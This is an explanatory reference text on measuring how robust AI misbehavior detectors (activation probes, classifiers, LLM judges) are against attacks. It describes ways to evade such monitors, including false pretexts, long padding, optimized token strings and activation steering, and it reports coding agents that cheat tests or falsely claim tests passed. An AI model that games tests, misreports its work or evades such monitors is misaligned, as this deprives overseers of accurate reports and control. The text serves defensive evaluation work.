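# Evaluating the robustness of learned misbehavior detectors under realistic and unrealistic attacks

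## What a misbehavior detector is and how attacks test it

A learned misbehavior detector is a classifier trained to score an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations for signs that a user is misusing the system or that the system itself is misbehaving. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for help breaking into a company's network, or a coding assistant might report work that it never did. When the detector flags a case, the system may refuse to answer, pass the case to a check that uses more compute, or send it to a human reviewer.

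Anyone who wants to do something a misbehavior detector flags has a reason to evade it. Robustness is how well the detector keeps working against such attackers, and evaluators measure it by attacking the detector themselves. The meaning of their results depends on which attacks they tried and whether anyone outside the laboratory could carry them out.

### Kinds of detector

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, the activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The simplest sort, a linear probe, computes

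$$s = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are weights and an offset learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squashes the result into a score between 0 and 1. A conversation may have thousands of tokens, so the designer must also decide how to turn many token scores into one. An average lets a long harmless text drown a short harmful one. A maximum lets a single odd token set off the alarm. Attention probes learn which tokens to weight most heavily.

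A probe adds almost no compute because it reads activations that the monitored model already produces. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors.

Text classifiers take the text itself as input. They are usually built by replacing an existing language model's output layer with one that produces a score, then training the model further on labelled examples. They don't need access to the monitored model's internals, but which text they receive matters a good deal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system at Anthropic that used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's answer. Attackers got past it with answers that looked harmless without the prompt. Its replacement scores the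 answer together with the conversation that produced it.

A prompted judge needs no special training. The developer writes instructions and gives them to a general-purpose language model with the transcript, and the model returns a verdict. The judge still counts as a learned detector because the underlying model learned from data, though not for this task. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a prompted judge in its study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands with little supervision. The judge's instructions for one behavior run to several pages and include a decision procedure and worked examples.

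LLM judges are expensive to run but often detect misbehavior well. In *Truthgate*, a preprint from a small lab, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents tasks that no honest solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. An LLM judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, while fixed rules applied to a log of the agents' actions caught 27 of the 55. However, these cheats were overt. When asked for a final report, the agents named the trick in every case, and a judge that saw only those reports did just as well.

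Developers often run detectors in series, with a cheap one screening everything and an expensive one checking only what the first flags. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second. This saves money, but the second stage never sees a case that the first misses, so an attacker needs to fool only one of them.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

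The detector flags a case when its score is above a threshold, which someone must choose. A miss is a case of misbehavior that the detector doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it does. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless conversations. Suppose a service handles one million harmless conversations a day and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%, which produces 1,000 false alarms a day. If 100 real attack attempts arrive on the same day and the detector catches 60 of them, reviewers face 1,060 flags, of which fewer than 6% are real. If they lower the threshold until the detector catches 90 attacks, and the false positive rate rises to 1% as a result, they face 10,090 flags,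 with 30 more real attacks and 9,000 more false alarms than before.

Real systems face this constraint. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of live traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited their use. The newer system flagged 0.05% in a trial on live traffic. On a million conversations, the earlier rate would produce 3,800 flags and the newer one 500. For tests during development, the team set several thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

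Many papers instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen misbehavior case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1, and chance is 0.5. The AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, including those that produce too many false positives for any service to use. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to catch agents that make false statements about everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught 18.9% of the false reports. It caught 56.8% at a rate of 2% and all of them at 5%.

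Even those figures make the detector look slightly better than it is. There were only 37 false reports, so 18.9% is seven of them. The false positive rate is per turn, and agents' runs on the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs.

McKenzie and colleagues found the same problem with a probe for "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those that could lead to substantial harm. Their best probe caught 43% of these at a false positive rate of 1%, and the best language-model baseline caught 55%. They concluded that neither was fit to be used alone where a false alarm would directly affect a user. A probe looked more useful as a first filter before a second check, with a much looser threshold.

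### A probe for cyberattacks and a probe for false test claims

This section uses two detectors as examples, both activation probes. The first, the cyber probe, scores a chatbot's activations as the chatbot processes a conversation, and flags conversations in which the user seeks help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put misuse probes of this sort into production. Harmless conversations are hard to distinguish from harmful ones because a student who asks how a famous breach worked, or a developer who wants her own code checked for security holes, uses much the same vocabulary as an attacker. For this probe, the adversary is the user, who can affect the activations only through the words of the prompt.

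The second, the test-claim probe, scores a coding agent's activations as the agent writes its report to the user. It flags reports that the tests passed when they failed or the agent never ran them. This happens in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe "overselling" of results in 1.8% of the sessions it took from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and its rubric treats "tests pass" as unsupported when the transcript shows no test run. *Why do models task game* classifies false claims of completion as "task gaming", along with other actions that only appear to complete a task. There may be no human adversary with this probe, because it is meant to catch the monitored model's own conduct.

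The closest published detectors each catch something slightly different. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent's activations while it writes code to flag tampered tests and hard-coded answers, rather than the claim made afterwards. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is closer to detecting false claims. It gave agents tasks with a missing file or a broken tool, and predicted from their activations whether they would admit the failure or fabricate a result, with an AUROC of about 0.89 just before the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues' probe scores reports, but it gets its activations by replaying the transcript through a different model from the one that wrote it.

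Positive cases need a careful definition. In a pilot by Ghosh, a small model faced contradictory tests, edited one of them and declared the task done. A label based only on the action log counted nine such runs as false claims, but the report had disclosed the edit in all nine. The test-claim probe is meant to detect false statements, so those runs are harmless cases for this probe, even if the editing itself was objectionable.

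Training labels cause similar problems. Jiang and colleagues compared monitors trained on every attempted shortcut with monitors trained only on shortcuts that worked. Where the agent could edit the tests, the second group recognized successful cheats well but scored between 0.133 and 0.650 AUROC on attempts in general. At the lower end of that range, a monitor rates most attempts as less suspicious than honest work. This failure occurred without an attacker, because the monitors had learned to detect successful cheats rather than all attempts.

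An operator who can re-run the tests hardly needs a probe to check this particular claim. The example is useful because an evaluator can run the tests outside the agent's reach and know for certain which false claims the probe missed. Evaluators can't be as certain about what the cyber probe missed, because whether a question about a vulnerability comes from an attacker is partly a matter of judgment.

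### Why accuracy on held-out data does not measure robustness

Developers normally test a classifier on held-out data, which are examples they set aside from training. If the cyber probe misses 10% of held-out attacks, an attack drawn at random from that collection has a 10% chance of getting through. But real attackers can adapt their attacks to the probe, which is already fixed when they arrive. They can try one wording, see whether the system refuses, and try another. Even if they learned nothing from refusals and each rewording had an independent 10% chance of passing, an attacker would succeed 41% of the time with five tries and 88% of the time with twenty. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

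*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so a defender who moves second can collect samples from it and train on them. When the defender moves first and the attack depends on the finished model, there is no fixed distribution to sample, and held-out data doesn't include inputs made in response to the detector.

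To measure a detector's robustness, an evaluator has to attack it. A perturbation is any change to a case, from a rewording to a direct edit of activations, that could alter the detector's score. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted actions and resources. An attacker with white-box access knows all of the detector's parameters, while one with black-box access knows only its outputs, or only that it exists.

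A static attack is fixed without regard to the detector. For example, an evaluator might run the cyber probe on a published list of prompts that fooled other systems. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat this particular detector. This distinction is separate from the one about access. A black-box attacker can adapt by watching for refusals, and an evaluator who has all the parameters may still only run an old list. Static tests have been a poor guide to robustness. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, note that defenses with high benchmark scores have repeatedly failed against attackers who knew how the defense worked.

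Such a test measures the evasion rate, which is the share of valid misbehavior cases that the detector misses under a named attack at a fixed threshold. A case is valid only if the misbehavior is still present after the attack. Suppose an evaluator rewrites 200 requests for help with a cyberattack, and the rewriting removes the request itself from 50 of them. If the probe misses 60 of the 150 valid cases that remain, the evasion rate is 40%. If the evaluator also counts the 50 harmless texts as misses, the reported rate rises to 55%, even though the probe was right not to flag them. The threshold must also stay fixed once the evaluator has seen the attack, because the attacker did not face a detector with the adjusted threshold. Li and colleagues followed the right order by choosing their threshold on a separate validation set and freezing it before the final test, though that test involved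 no attack.

Detectors also fail under distribution shift, a change in the data that no one has optimized against the detector, such as users starting to paste in longer documents or write in another language. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests for shift by having models give honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm. Shift can do severe damage. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, one attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones.

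Nobody had searched for a prompt length that would fool that probe. But an attacker who knew about the weakness could pad a prompt on purpose, and the same text would then be an attack. Shifts and attacks differ in how the cases are selected, and this affects the remedy. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved it noticeably. Retraining on such examples suits a shift, which doesn't change while the developer retrains. Against an adaptive attacker, it helps only until the attacker changes the wording again.

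### From spam filters to language-model monitors

Spammers and malware writers had reason to evade learned filters long before chatbots existed, and Evtimov and colleagues trace research on classifiers under adversarial pressure back to papers from 2004 and 2005. A separate line of work began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues observed that minor changes to an image, typically too small for a person to see, could make a neural network mislabel it. Hundreds of researchers studied the problem, many of them citing security as the reason, and they developed standard attacks and scored models by their accuracy under pixel changes of bounded size. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that most of this work had little contact with the earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion, and that its rules matched no identifiable security problem. After examining deployed systems with millions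 of users, Evtimov and colleagues agreed that most relevant attackers could not make such tiny changes and had cruder methods that were just as hard to stop. Monitors for language models are the most recent targets. Their attackers mostly type ordinary text, so they resemble spammers more than researchers who alter pixels, but activation probes also make it possible again to test a detector with small numerical edits that no user could type.

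## What makes a perturbation realistic

Whether a perturbation is realistic depends on the attacker's access as well as on the perturbation itself. Suppose an evaluator adds small numbers to a chatbot's activations, and the cyber probe's score drops below its threshold. A user couldn't do this, because users supply only text. An engineer at the company that runs the chatbot could, and so could a thief who had copied the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it).

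A perturbation is realistic if a specified adversary could make it with its level of access and the misbehavior would still succeed. We therefore cannot say whether activation edits are realistic without specifying the adversary.

### Five action spaces

An action space is the set of changes that a threat model permits. Gilmer and colleagues describe five action spaces, which differ in whether the attacker chooses the starting point and in what the final input must preserve.

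- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives a randomly drawn example and may change it only in ways that a person can't detect.
- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker still doesn't choose the example, but may change it as much as it likes if the content survives. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may build any input from scratch, as long as a person would take it for a real one. Someone banned from a building might wear a disguise that gets past both the face-recognition cameras and the guards.
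- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may build any input that carries its payload. A spam email must still advertise something, and malware must still run.
- *Unconstrained input.* Anything goes. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera whatever he likes.

Their example of a content-preserving attack is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. The platform runs a classifier that looks for copies of the match, so pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers can see the alteration but don't mind because they are watching for free. The pirate has to keep the match watchable but has no reason to keep the change small.

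Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and as of 2018 they had found no compelling case. Subtlety can help, for instance by letting an attack run longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can make an obvious one or start from a different example.

The attacker facing the cyber probe has a content-constrained action space. He can write any prompt that gets him the help he wants. His freedom depends on how specific his goal is. An attacker willing to break into any company can ask about whichever software draws the least attention, while one targeting a particular company has to ask about the software it runs. An evaluator who takes 200 fixed requests and allows only rewordings of each is testing the content-preserving space. This fits the second attacker fairly well but is too strict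 for the first, so the measured evasion rate may be lower than what the first attacker could achieve.

### Four constraints on a real attack

The five action spaces are too coarse to determine whether a particular change is realistic. Malware researchers have needed more exact criteria, because a careless change can stop a program from working. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives four constraints that anyone designing an attack should state in advance.

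The available transformations are the changes the attacker can make. In their own attack on an Android malware detector, Pierazzi and colleagues only added code, taken from harmless apps, because adding code couldn't damage the malicious part. A chatbot user can add, delete or reword text up to the service's length limit, and perhaps attach files.

Preserved semantics means that the altered object must still do what the attacker needs. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of automated tests that both versions must pass. For the cyber probe, the natural test is whether the chatbot's answer to the altered prompt would still help an attacker. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite attack prompts as stories, they used another model to verify that the answers to the rewritten prompts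 were harmful.

To be plausible, an altered object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Pierazzi and colleagues concede that this is more subjective than preserved semantics, and assessing it usually takes human judges. Plausibility matters only when someone inspects the object. If a company's reviewers read only the conversations that the cyber probe flags, they never see one that evades it, so the attacker doesn't need to make it look genuine. He has some reason to make his prompts look ordinary if the company also audits a random sample of traffic.

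Finally, the attack must be robust to preprocessing, meaning that it survives the ordinary filters and clean-up steps around the classifier. One earlier attack on Android detectors disguised malware by adding features to the app's manifest, a file that lists, among other things, what the app may access. A simple check for unused permissions could remove those additions. A chat service might similarly remove invisible characters, cut off long prompts, or reject text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability.

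All four depend on who the adversary is. Someone running a stolen model can make more kinds of changes than a user of the official service and isn't subject to its filters.

### Changing an object and changing its numbers

Evaluators often find it easier to change the numbers that a classifier takes as input than the object those numbers represent. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects, such as apps, emails or conversations, the problem space. The feature space is the set of numerical lists that the classifier takes as input. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features $x = \varphi(z)$. In the Android detector they attacked, $x$ is a list of zeros and ones recording which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. For an activation probe, $z$ is the conversation, $\varphi$ is the monitored model's computation up to the layer the probe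 reads, and $x$ is the list of activations.

An attack in feature space is a change $\delta$ chosen to make the classifier mislabel $x + \delta$. Such a change is easy to compute for a linear probe. The probe's score increases with the weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot a$, and subtracting $c\,w$ from $a$ lowers that sum by $c\lVert w \rVert^2$, so a large enough $c$ brings any conversation's score below any threshold. An evaluator who allows unlimited edits to activations will therefore measure an evasion rate of 100% against every linear probe, regardless of its quality.

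A real attacker has to submit an object, such as a program, and there may be no object with the features they want. For example, a crude malware detector might use two features, the number of function calls in a program and the number of different functions it calls. A search might find that a program with two calls to five different functions would evade the detector. But no such program exists, because two calls can't reach five functions.

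Even when a suitable object exists, changing it tends to alter other features as well. An attacker who adds a harmless-looking function call to an app must also supply valid parameters and import the code on which the call depends. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting extra changes side-effect features, $\eta$. If the attacker wanted the change $\delta^*$ and applied a real transformation $T$ to get it, the features of the new object are

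$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

The side effects weren't chosen to fool the classifier, so they may help the attack or ruin it. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real object can succeed only if a successful attack exists in feature space within the limits that the real constraints impose. That condition isn't sufficient in general, but it becomes sufficient if the attacker knows real transformations that can produce every permitted change to the features. This is roughly true of digital images, since an attacker can set each pixel separately.

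Even so, real attacks are not necessarily rare. Pierazzi and colleagues went on to build an attack that assumed full knowledge of the detector. It generated thousands of working, inconspicuous malicious apps that evaded the detector, taking a few minutes per app on average.

### Small, fluent, simple and common changes

Because realism is hard to measure, evaluators often use something easier in its place.

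For images, the usual proxy for realism is the size of the change, which is easy to compute but often misleading. Shifting a picture by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it counts as a large change because many pixel values change. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that was the best available at resisting small pixel changes. When they altered only the background and left the digits readable, the classifier got every image wrong. They then drew a line at a random angle across each image, which requires no knowledge of the classifier, and it took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

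For text, the usual substitute is fluency. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a blog post about research at the University of Luxembourg, treats an attack as highly realistic when it deceives human readers as well as the model. The researchers showed 378 people texts altered by nine published attack methods. The readers understood the original intent of about 72% of the altered texts, compared with nearly 89% of the originals. Over 60% of participants thought the altered texts were probably computer-generated, compared with 21% for the originals. These attacks would work poorly for phishing, where the victim has to believe the email. But the cyber probe's attacker is writing to a chatbot and is the only person who has to read the exchange, so clumsy text doesn't matter if the chatbot still gives a useful answer.

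Real attackers are not always subtle. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. An attack tool sent the decoy its full instructions, which were long and conspicuous and included an elaborate fiction to discourage the model from refusing. The operators were looking for unguarded models, so they may have seen little need to hide. But their prompt came from a real attack, and a test limited to short, natural-sounding text would exclude it.

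Simplicity is a better guide to realism, since attackers tend to prefer whatever takes the least work. Researchers have designed stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that it is much easier to knock the sign over. However, a complicated attack can become easy once someone automates it. An attacker with the finished tool could run the Android attack without understanding the sophisticated program analysis it relies on.

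How often attackers make a change is a separate question from whether they can make it. An evaluator needs to know the frequency to estimate the total harm from a change, but a change that nobody has tried yet may still be available to anyone with an account. Typing errors are common in ordinary traffic, but they pose little threat unless they happen to lower the probe's score.

### Five changes to a cyberattack request

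The adversary for the cyber probe is a user with an ordinary account who wants help breaking into a network. Given this adversary, it is easy to judge whether some of the following changes are realistic, but surprisingly hard for others.

A paraphrase is realistic by any standard. Google reports that attackers have posed as cybersecurity researchers, or as students in capture-the-flag contests (competitions in hacking systems set up for practice), to get help that Gemini would otherwise have refused. In one of Google's cases, an attacker asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system and got a refusal. The attacker then presented the same problem as a contest exercise, received useful help, and kept using the pretext for several weeks. Business Standard's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* reports that a ransomware gang got a coding agent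 to carry out hundreds of malicious operations by falsely claiming that the hacking was part of a simulation. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes prompt logs that Cisco's threat researchers collected from attackers' computers. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or trickery, and a plain claim of permission was usually enough.

These incidents show what attackers write and that the models often complied, but not whether an activation probe would have flagged the conversations. Kramár and colleagues provide more direct evidence by testing probes on attacks rewritten as stories. The probe they selected for further experiments missed 42.46% of these rewrites, compared with 8.58% of plain attack prompts.

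Users of some services can also add very long harmless context to a request. To build their long prompts, Kramár and colleagues placed a harmful request before, after or inside the code of several public software projects. The harmless prompts they made in much the same way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A user could not paste that much text into a service with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The attack also requires the chatbot to find the request among the code and act on it. The padding is equally realistic whether or not it fools the probe. The attention probe described earlier missed most long attacks, while the selected probe missed only 3.03% of them.

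It is harder to judge whether a string of odd tokens is realistic. An attacker can use a program to search for a nonsensical string that changes how a model behaves, then append it to his request. Any user can paste such a string, but finding one that lowers the probe's score requires either the probe's parameters or some feedback from the service on whether each attempt is getting closer. Without either, the attacker can only reuse strings that other people found for other purposes.

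Kramár and colleagues tested a list of published jailbreaks, which are disguises that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The list included appended strings of this type. When they applied the jailbreaks to the plain attack prompts, the selected probe missed 2.41%, a lower rate than without the jailbreaks. The miss rate of a simple linear probe that averages over tokens rose from 13.69% to 70.48%. Nobody had optimized these jailbreaks against either probe, so the results apply to a user who copies what he finds online and are a poor guide to what he could do if he could run the search himself.

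Users cannot edit a model's activations directly, and Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost no such edit matches the effect of a prompt the user could have written. They study steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so all possible prompts together can produce only a finite number of points in a continuous space of activations. Adding a list of numbers to one of those points almost always gives a point that no prompt produces. Under assumptions that fit how developers normally train models, Mishra and colleagues prove that the probability of a steered activation exactly matching one from any prompt is zero. Apart from rounding, this holds for tiny edits as well as large ones.

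They also tried to find matching prompts for three small models. Their search algorithm recovered the original prompt from unedited activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as if there had been no steering.

But an attacker doesn't need an exact match. A probe reduces thousands of numbers to a single score, so very different activations can produce the same score. A prompt whose activations look nothing like the edited ones could still score below the threshold. Mishra and colleagues prove that a user can't reproduce the edit exactly, but this doesn't settle whether the user can evade the probe in some other way. They leave near matches to future work, and their proof doesn't cover models that store numbers at reduced precision,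 although one test on such a model gave the same result.

Their tests of refusal training show how much results can differ between the two kinds of attack. On 572 harmful requests, a simple text attack got an ordinary version of Llama 3 to comply 93% of the time, and steering did so 99% of the time. On a version trained to resist changes to its internal activations, the text attack never worked, but steering still worked 91% of the time. Someone who saw only the steering results could not tell that the second model resists the text attack, which is the difference that matters to users.

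Someone with stolen weights can make such an edit, and Mishra and colleagues accept that steering is a real risk wherever the adversary controls the model. It is less clear why a thief would use steering to fool the cyber probe. As with the stop sign, he has an easier option, because he is running the model on his own computers and can leave the probe out.

The stolen weights would be more useful for preparing an attack on the official service. The thief could search on his own copy for a prompt that evades the probe, then send it to the service as an ordinary user, perhaps because he wants a tool or an account that only the service provides. If he stole the probe as well, he can check each attempt exactly. If he didn't, he has to train a substitute and hope it behaves similarly. Either way, he can influence the real probe only through text. To model this thief, an evaluator should give the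 attack full knowledge of the probe but allow it to change only the words of the prompt.

### Four grades of realism

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) divides attacks on text classifiers, botnet detectors and malware detectors into realistic and unrealistic ones. Two labels are too few for the cases above because they don't show the reader which part of an attack is uncertain. For example, whether an optimized string of odd tokens is realistic depends on whether the service lets the attacker make enough attempts. The four grades below are this reference's own scheme, not an established standard. Each grade applies to a whole threat model, which includes the adversary, its access and the perturbation.

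A threat model is *documented* if there is a record of a real adversary of the named kind making this type of change against a comparable system. The evaluator should cite the record, such as an incident report or a set of prompt logs, and give its date. The record doesn't have to show that the change evaded the detector under test, since the evaluation tests that.

A perturbation is *feasible* if nobody has recorded such an attack but the adversary could carry it out with their ordinary access. To show this, someone must perform the attack through the same interface the adversary would use, and the misbehavior must still succeed.

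A perturbation is *conditional* if it would be feasible under some further assumption, such as that the attacker has stolen the probe's parameters. The evaluator has to state the assumption, give some reason to think it could hold, and demonstrate the attack under that assumption.

A *stress test* uses perturbations that no known adversary can produce. The evaluator needs no evidence about attackers but should say what they hope to learn about the detector. A weakness that shows up only in a stress test may be an interesting research problem without being a threat that anyone faces, a distinction reflected in the title of *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), a short piece about adversarial examples.

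| Change | Adversary | Grade | Grounds or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with a false pretext | Ordinary user | Documented | Incidents reported by Google, Business Standard and Biasini |
| Very long harmless context | Ordinary user | Feasible | The service accepts long prompts, and a trial shows that the chatbot still gives the help |
| Odd tokens optimized against the probe | Ordinary user | Conditional | The service allows many attempts and reveals which ones the probe flagged |
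| Direct edit of activations | Ordinary user | Stress test | Users can supply only text |
| Prompt developed on stolen weights, then sent to the live service | Thief with an account | Conditional | Someone has stolen the model, and the thief has the probe or a good substitute |

An attack that combines several steps should get the grade of its least realistic step. For example, a contest pretext alone is graded "documented", but adding a string that the attacker could find only with the probe's parameters changes the grade to "conditional".

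The grades describe the evidence about attackers, not how dangerous each change is. Documented attacks are a biased sample. Cisco's researchers had logs to study because attackers left them behind, and the ransomware gang's chats were discovered because the gang accidentally exposed a server to the internet. More careful attackers presumably leave fewer traces, so a developer who tests only documented changes may be measuring how well the detector handles careless attackers.

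### Whether realism is too subjective to use

One could object that judging realism depends on opinion. Two evaluators might disagree about whether a criminal would spend a week searching for a prompt, and no laboratory experiment would settle the disagreement.

Some of that disagreement goes away when the evaluators write down their assumptions. "A determined user could do this" is hard to dispute or check, but a service's operator can check the claim that "a user can send 10,000 prompts before the service suspends the account." If the evaluators still disagree about how likely someone is to steal the weights, they can at least agree that the result is conditional on theft. A reader who finds the theft far-fetched can then rely less on the result.

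Realism also changes over time, sometimes quickly. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* acknowledges that its survey predates the recent surge in large language models, which can produce fluent text that readers may find far less suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues found no case that required undetectable changes, but that was in 2018. Nobody could use a padded prompt of 900,000 tokens until companies offered models that could accept one that long.

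For this reason, each grade should include a date and its assumption, for example "feasible as of October 2026, on a service that accepts prompts of one million tokens". If the company later cuts the limit to 100,000 tokens, a reader can see that the grade no longer holds for prompts of 900,000 tokens. The old evasion rate still correctly measures how the probe handled those prompts, but users can no longer send them, so the evaluator needs to run a new test at the shorter length.

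## Which changes the attacker may make, and how to check them

A grade such as "feasible" isn't enough to run a test. Evaluators also have to decide which altered prompts count as attacks, and they should do so before the attack starts, because once they have seen which prompts beat the probe, they can too easily find reasons to leave some out. Research on image classifiers had a shared rule, the bound on pixel changes. *Position* (2025), an essay on adversarial machine learning, argues that work on language models often lets the attacker write any prompt, and that progress has become hard to track.

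### The attack as a search under constraints

Let $z$ be a case of misbehavior, such as a request for help breaking into a network. The attacker picks a change $T$ from the action space $\mathcal{A}$. The detector gives the changed case a score $s(T(z))$ and misses it if the score is no higher than the threshold $t$. The attacker's problem is then to

$$\text{find } T \in \mathcal{A} \text{ such that } s(T(z)) \le t,$$

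$$\text{subject to } M(T(z)) = 1, \quad D(T(z)) = 1, \quad C(T) \le B.$$

$M$ equals 1 if the misbehavior survives the change, and $D$ equals 1 if the deployed system accepts the changed case. $C$ is the resources the attacker uses to find and apply the change, and $B$ is the budget. Two of the constraints of Pierazzi and colleagues, plausibility and preprocessing, fall under $D$ because they matter only where a person or a filter could stop the case.

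Suppose the claim is that an ordinary user could disguise a request well enough to get past the cyber probe. An evaluator might write it down like this:

| Part of the problem | Written constraint | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Any text in the user's own messages, up to 8,000 tokens | The test program, which blocks everything else |
| Misbehavior survives | The answer would help someone break into the network in the original request | Two security specialists who can't see the probe's score |
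| System accepts the case | The prompt gets through the service's filters and reaches the chatbot | A private copy of the live service |
| Cost | At most 100 prompts per request | The query log |

The evaluator also has to choose the starting cases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, include the distribution of the attacker's goals in their definition of a threat model, along with the success criteria and the conditions of the attack. They looked at ten prompts about political activities that an earlier study had used as examples of forbidden requests. Of the ten, one clearly asked for something the provider's policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A test that starts from prompts like these includes invalid cases even before the attacker changes them, so the evaluator should check the original requests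 as well as the altered ones.

Detectors that take tables of numbers need different constraints. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) attacked models that score credit or detect phishing and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Their constraints cover which features the attacker can change, each feature's range and type, and how features relate to each other. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. They turn each relation into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies it. For this relation the penalty is $\max(0, \text{open} - \text{total})$, so a row with seven open accounts but only five in total has a penalty of 2. The attack tries to fool the model while reducing the penalties to zero, and a program can check the result instantly.

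However, these constraints only exclude impossible rows. They don't ensure that a modified botnet would still work, and Simonetto and colleagues assume that the true label stays the same as long as the change is small. With an activation probe, the evaluator can avoid impossible activations by editing the prompt and running the model on it, because any activations the model produces are possible.

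### Checking the three conditions

An evaluator checking that the misbehavior survives needs a criterion that matches the attacker's goal. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, human labelers counted an answer as harmful if the model showed intent to comply, even if its malicious code wouldn't have run. That criterion is reasonable for studying whether models refuse, but someone trying to break into a network needs code that works. An evaluator who used it for the cyber probe would count many answers that are useless to the attacker.

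For the test-claim probe, the check must include both re-running the tests and having a person or a judge compare the outcome with what the report claims. The comparison is easy to forget, but a rewording can change the claim. For example, it might turn "all tests pass" into "the tests should pass now", which is a prediction rather than a false report. If the probe gives the new sentence a low score, that score is arguably correct.

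People who label cases shouldn't know which result would suit the evaluator. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov et al., 2025), two of the researchers independently labelled 2,000 chatbot answers without knowing which attack or model had produced each one. They counted an answer as a success only if it was both harmful and relevant to the request, which excluded alarming answers that had drifted away from what the attacker wanted.

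The simplest way to check that the system accepts a case is to send the case through it. Many attack programs search over tokens rather than letters, and some token sequences are impossible to type. For example, a search may settle on the tokens "net" and "work", side by side. When a user types them, the service may convert the letters into the single token "network", and the model then computes different activations. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for attack research, notes that such merges also happen where the user's text meets the markers that the service wraps around each message. Its filter discards any sequence that a user could not produce through text. An evaluator who skips this check may report that the cyber probe missed an input that the probe could never receive.

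The attacker's use of resources is the easiest condition to check, if someone kept a log. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) fixes the number of queries and adds up the computation an attack uses, measured in FLOPs (individual arithmetic operations). This puts very different attacks on one scale, though it doesn't count the hours a person spends typing prompts by hand. Any limit the evaluator chooses also has to cover the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one jailbreak could succeed with any of 392 answers and the other had only one answer. A prompt with a 1% chance of success has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

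### A numerical limit on odd text

Two evaluators will apply a constraint like "the prompt must look like ordinary text" differently. Boreiko and colleagues replaced it with a number that anyone can recompute. They studied jailbreaks rather than detectors, so they counted an attack as successful when an LLM judge decided that the chatbot had complied with a harmful request. Their attacker sends one message and receives one reply, and can't remove the developer's safety instructions or write the beginning of the reply.

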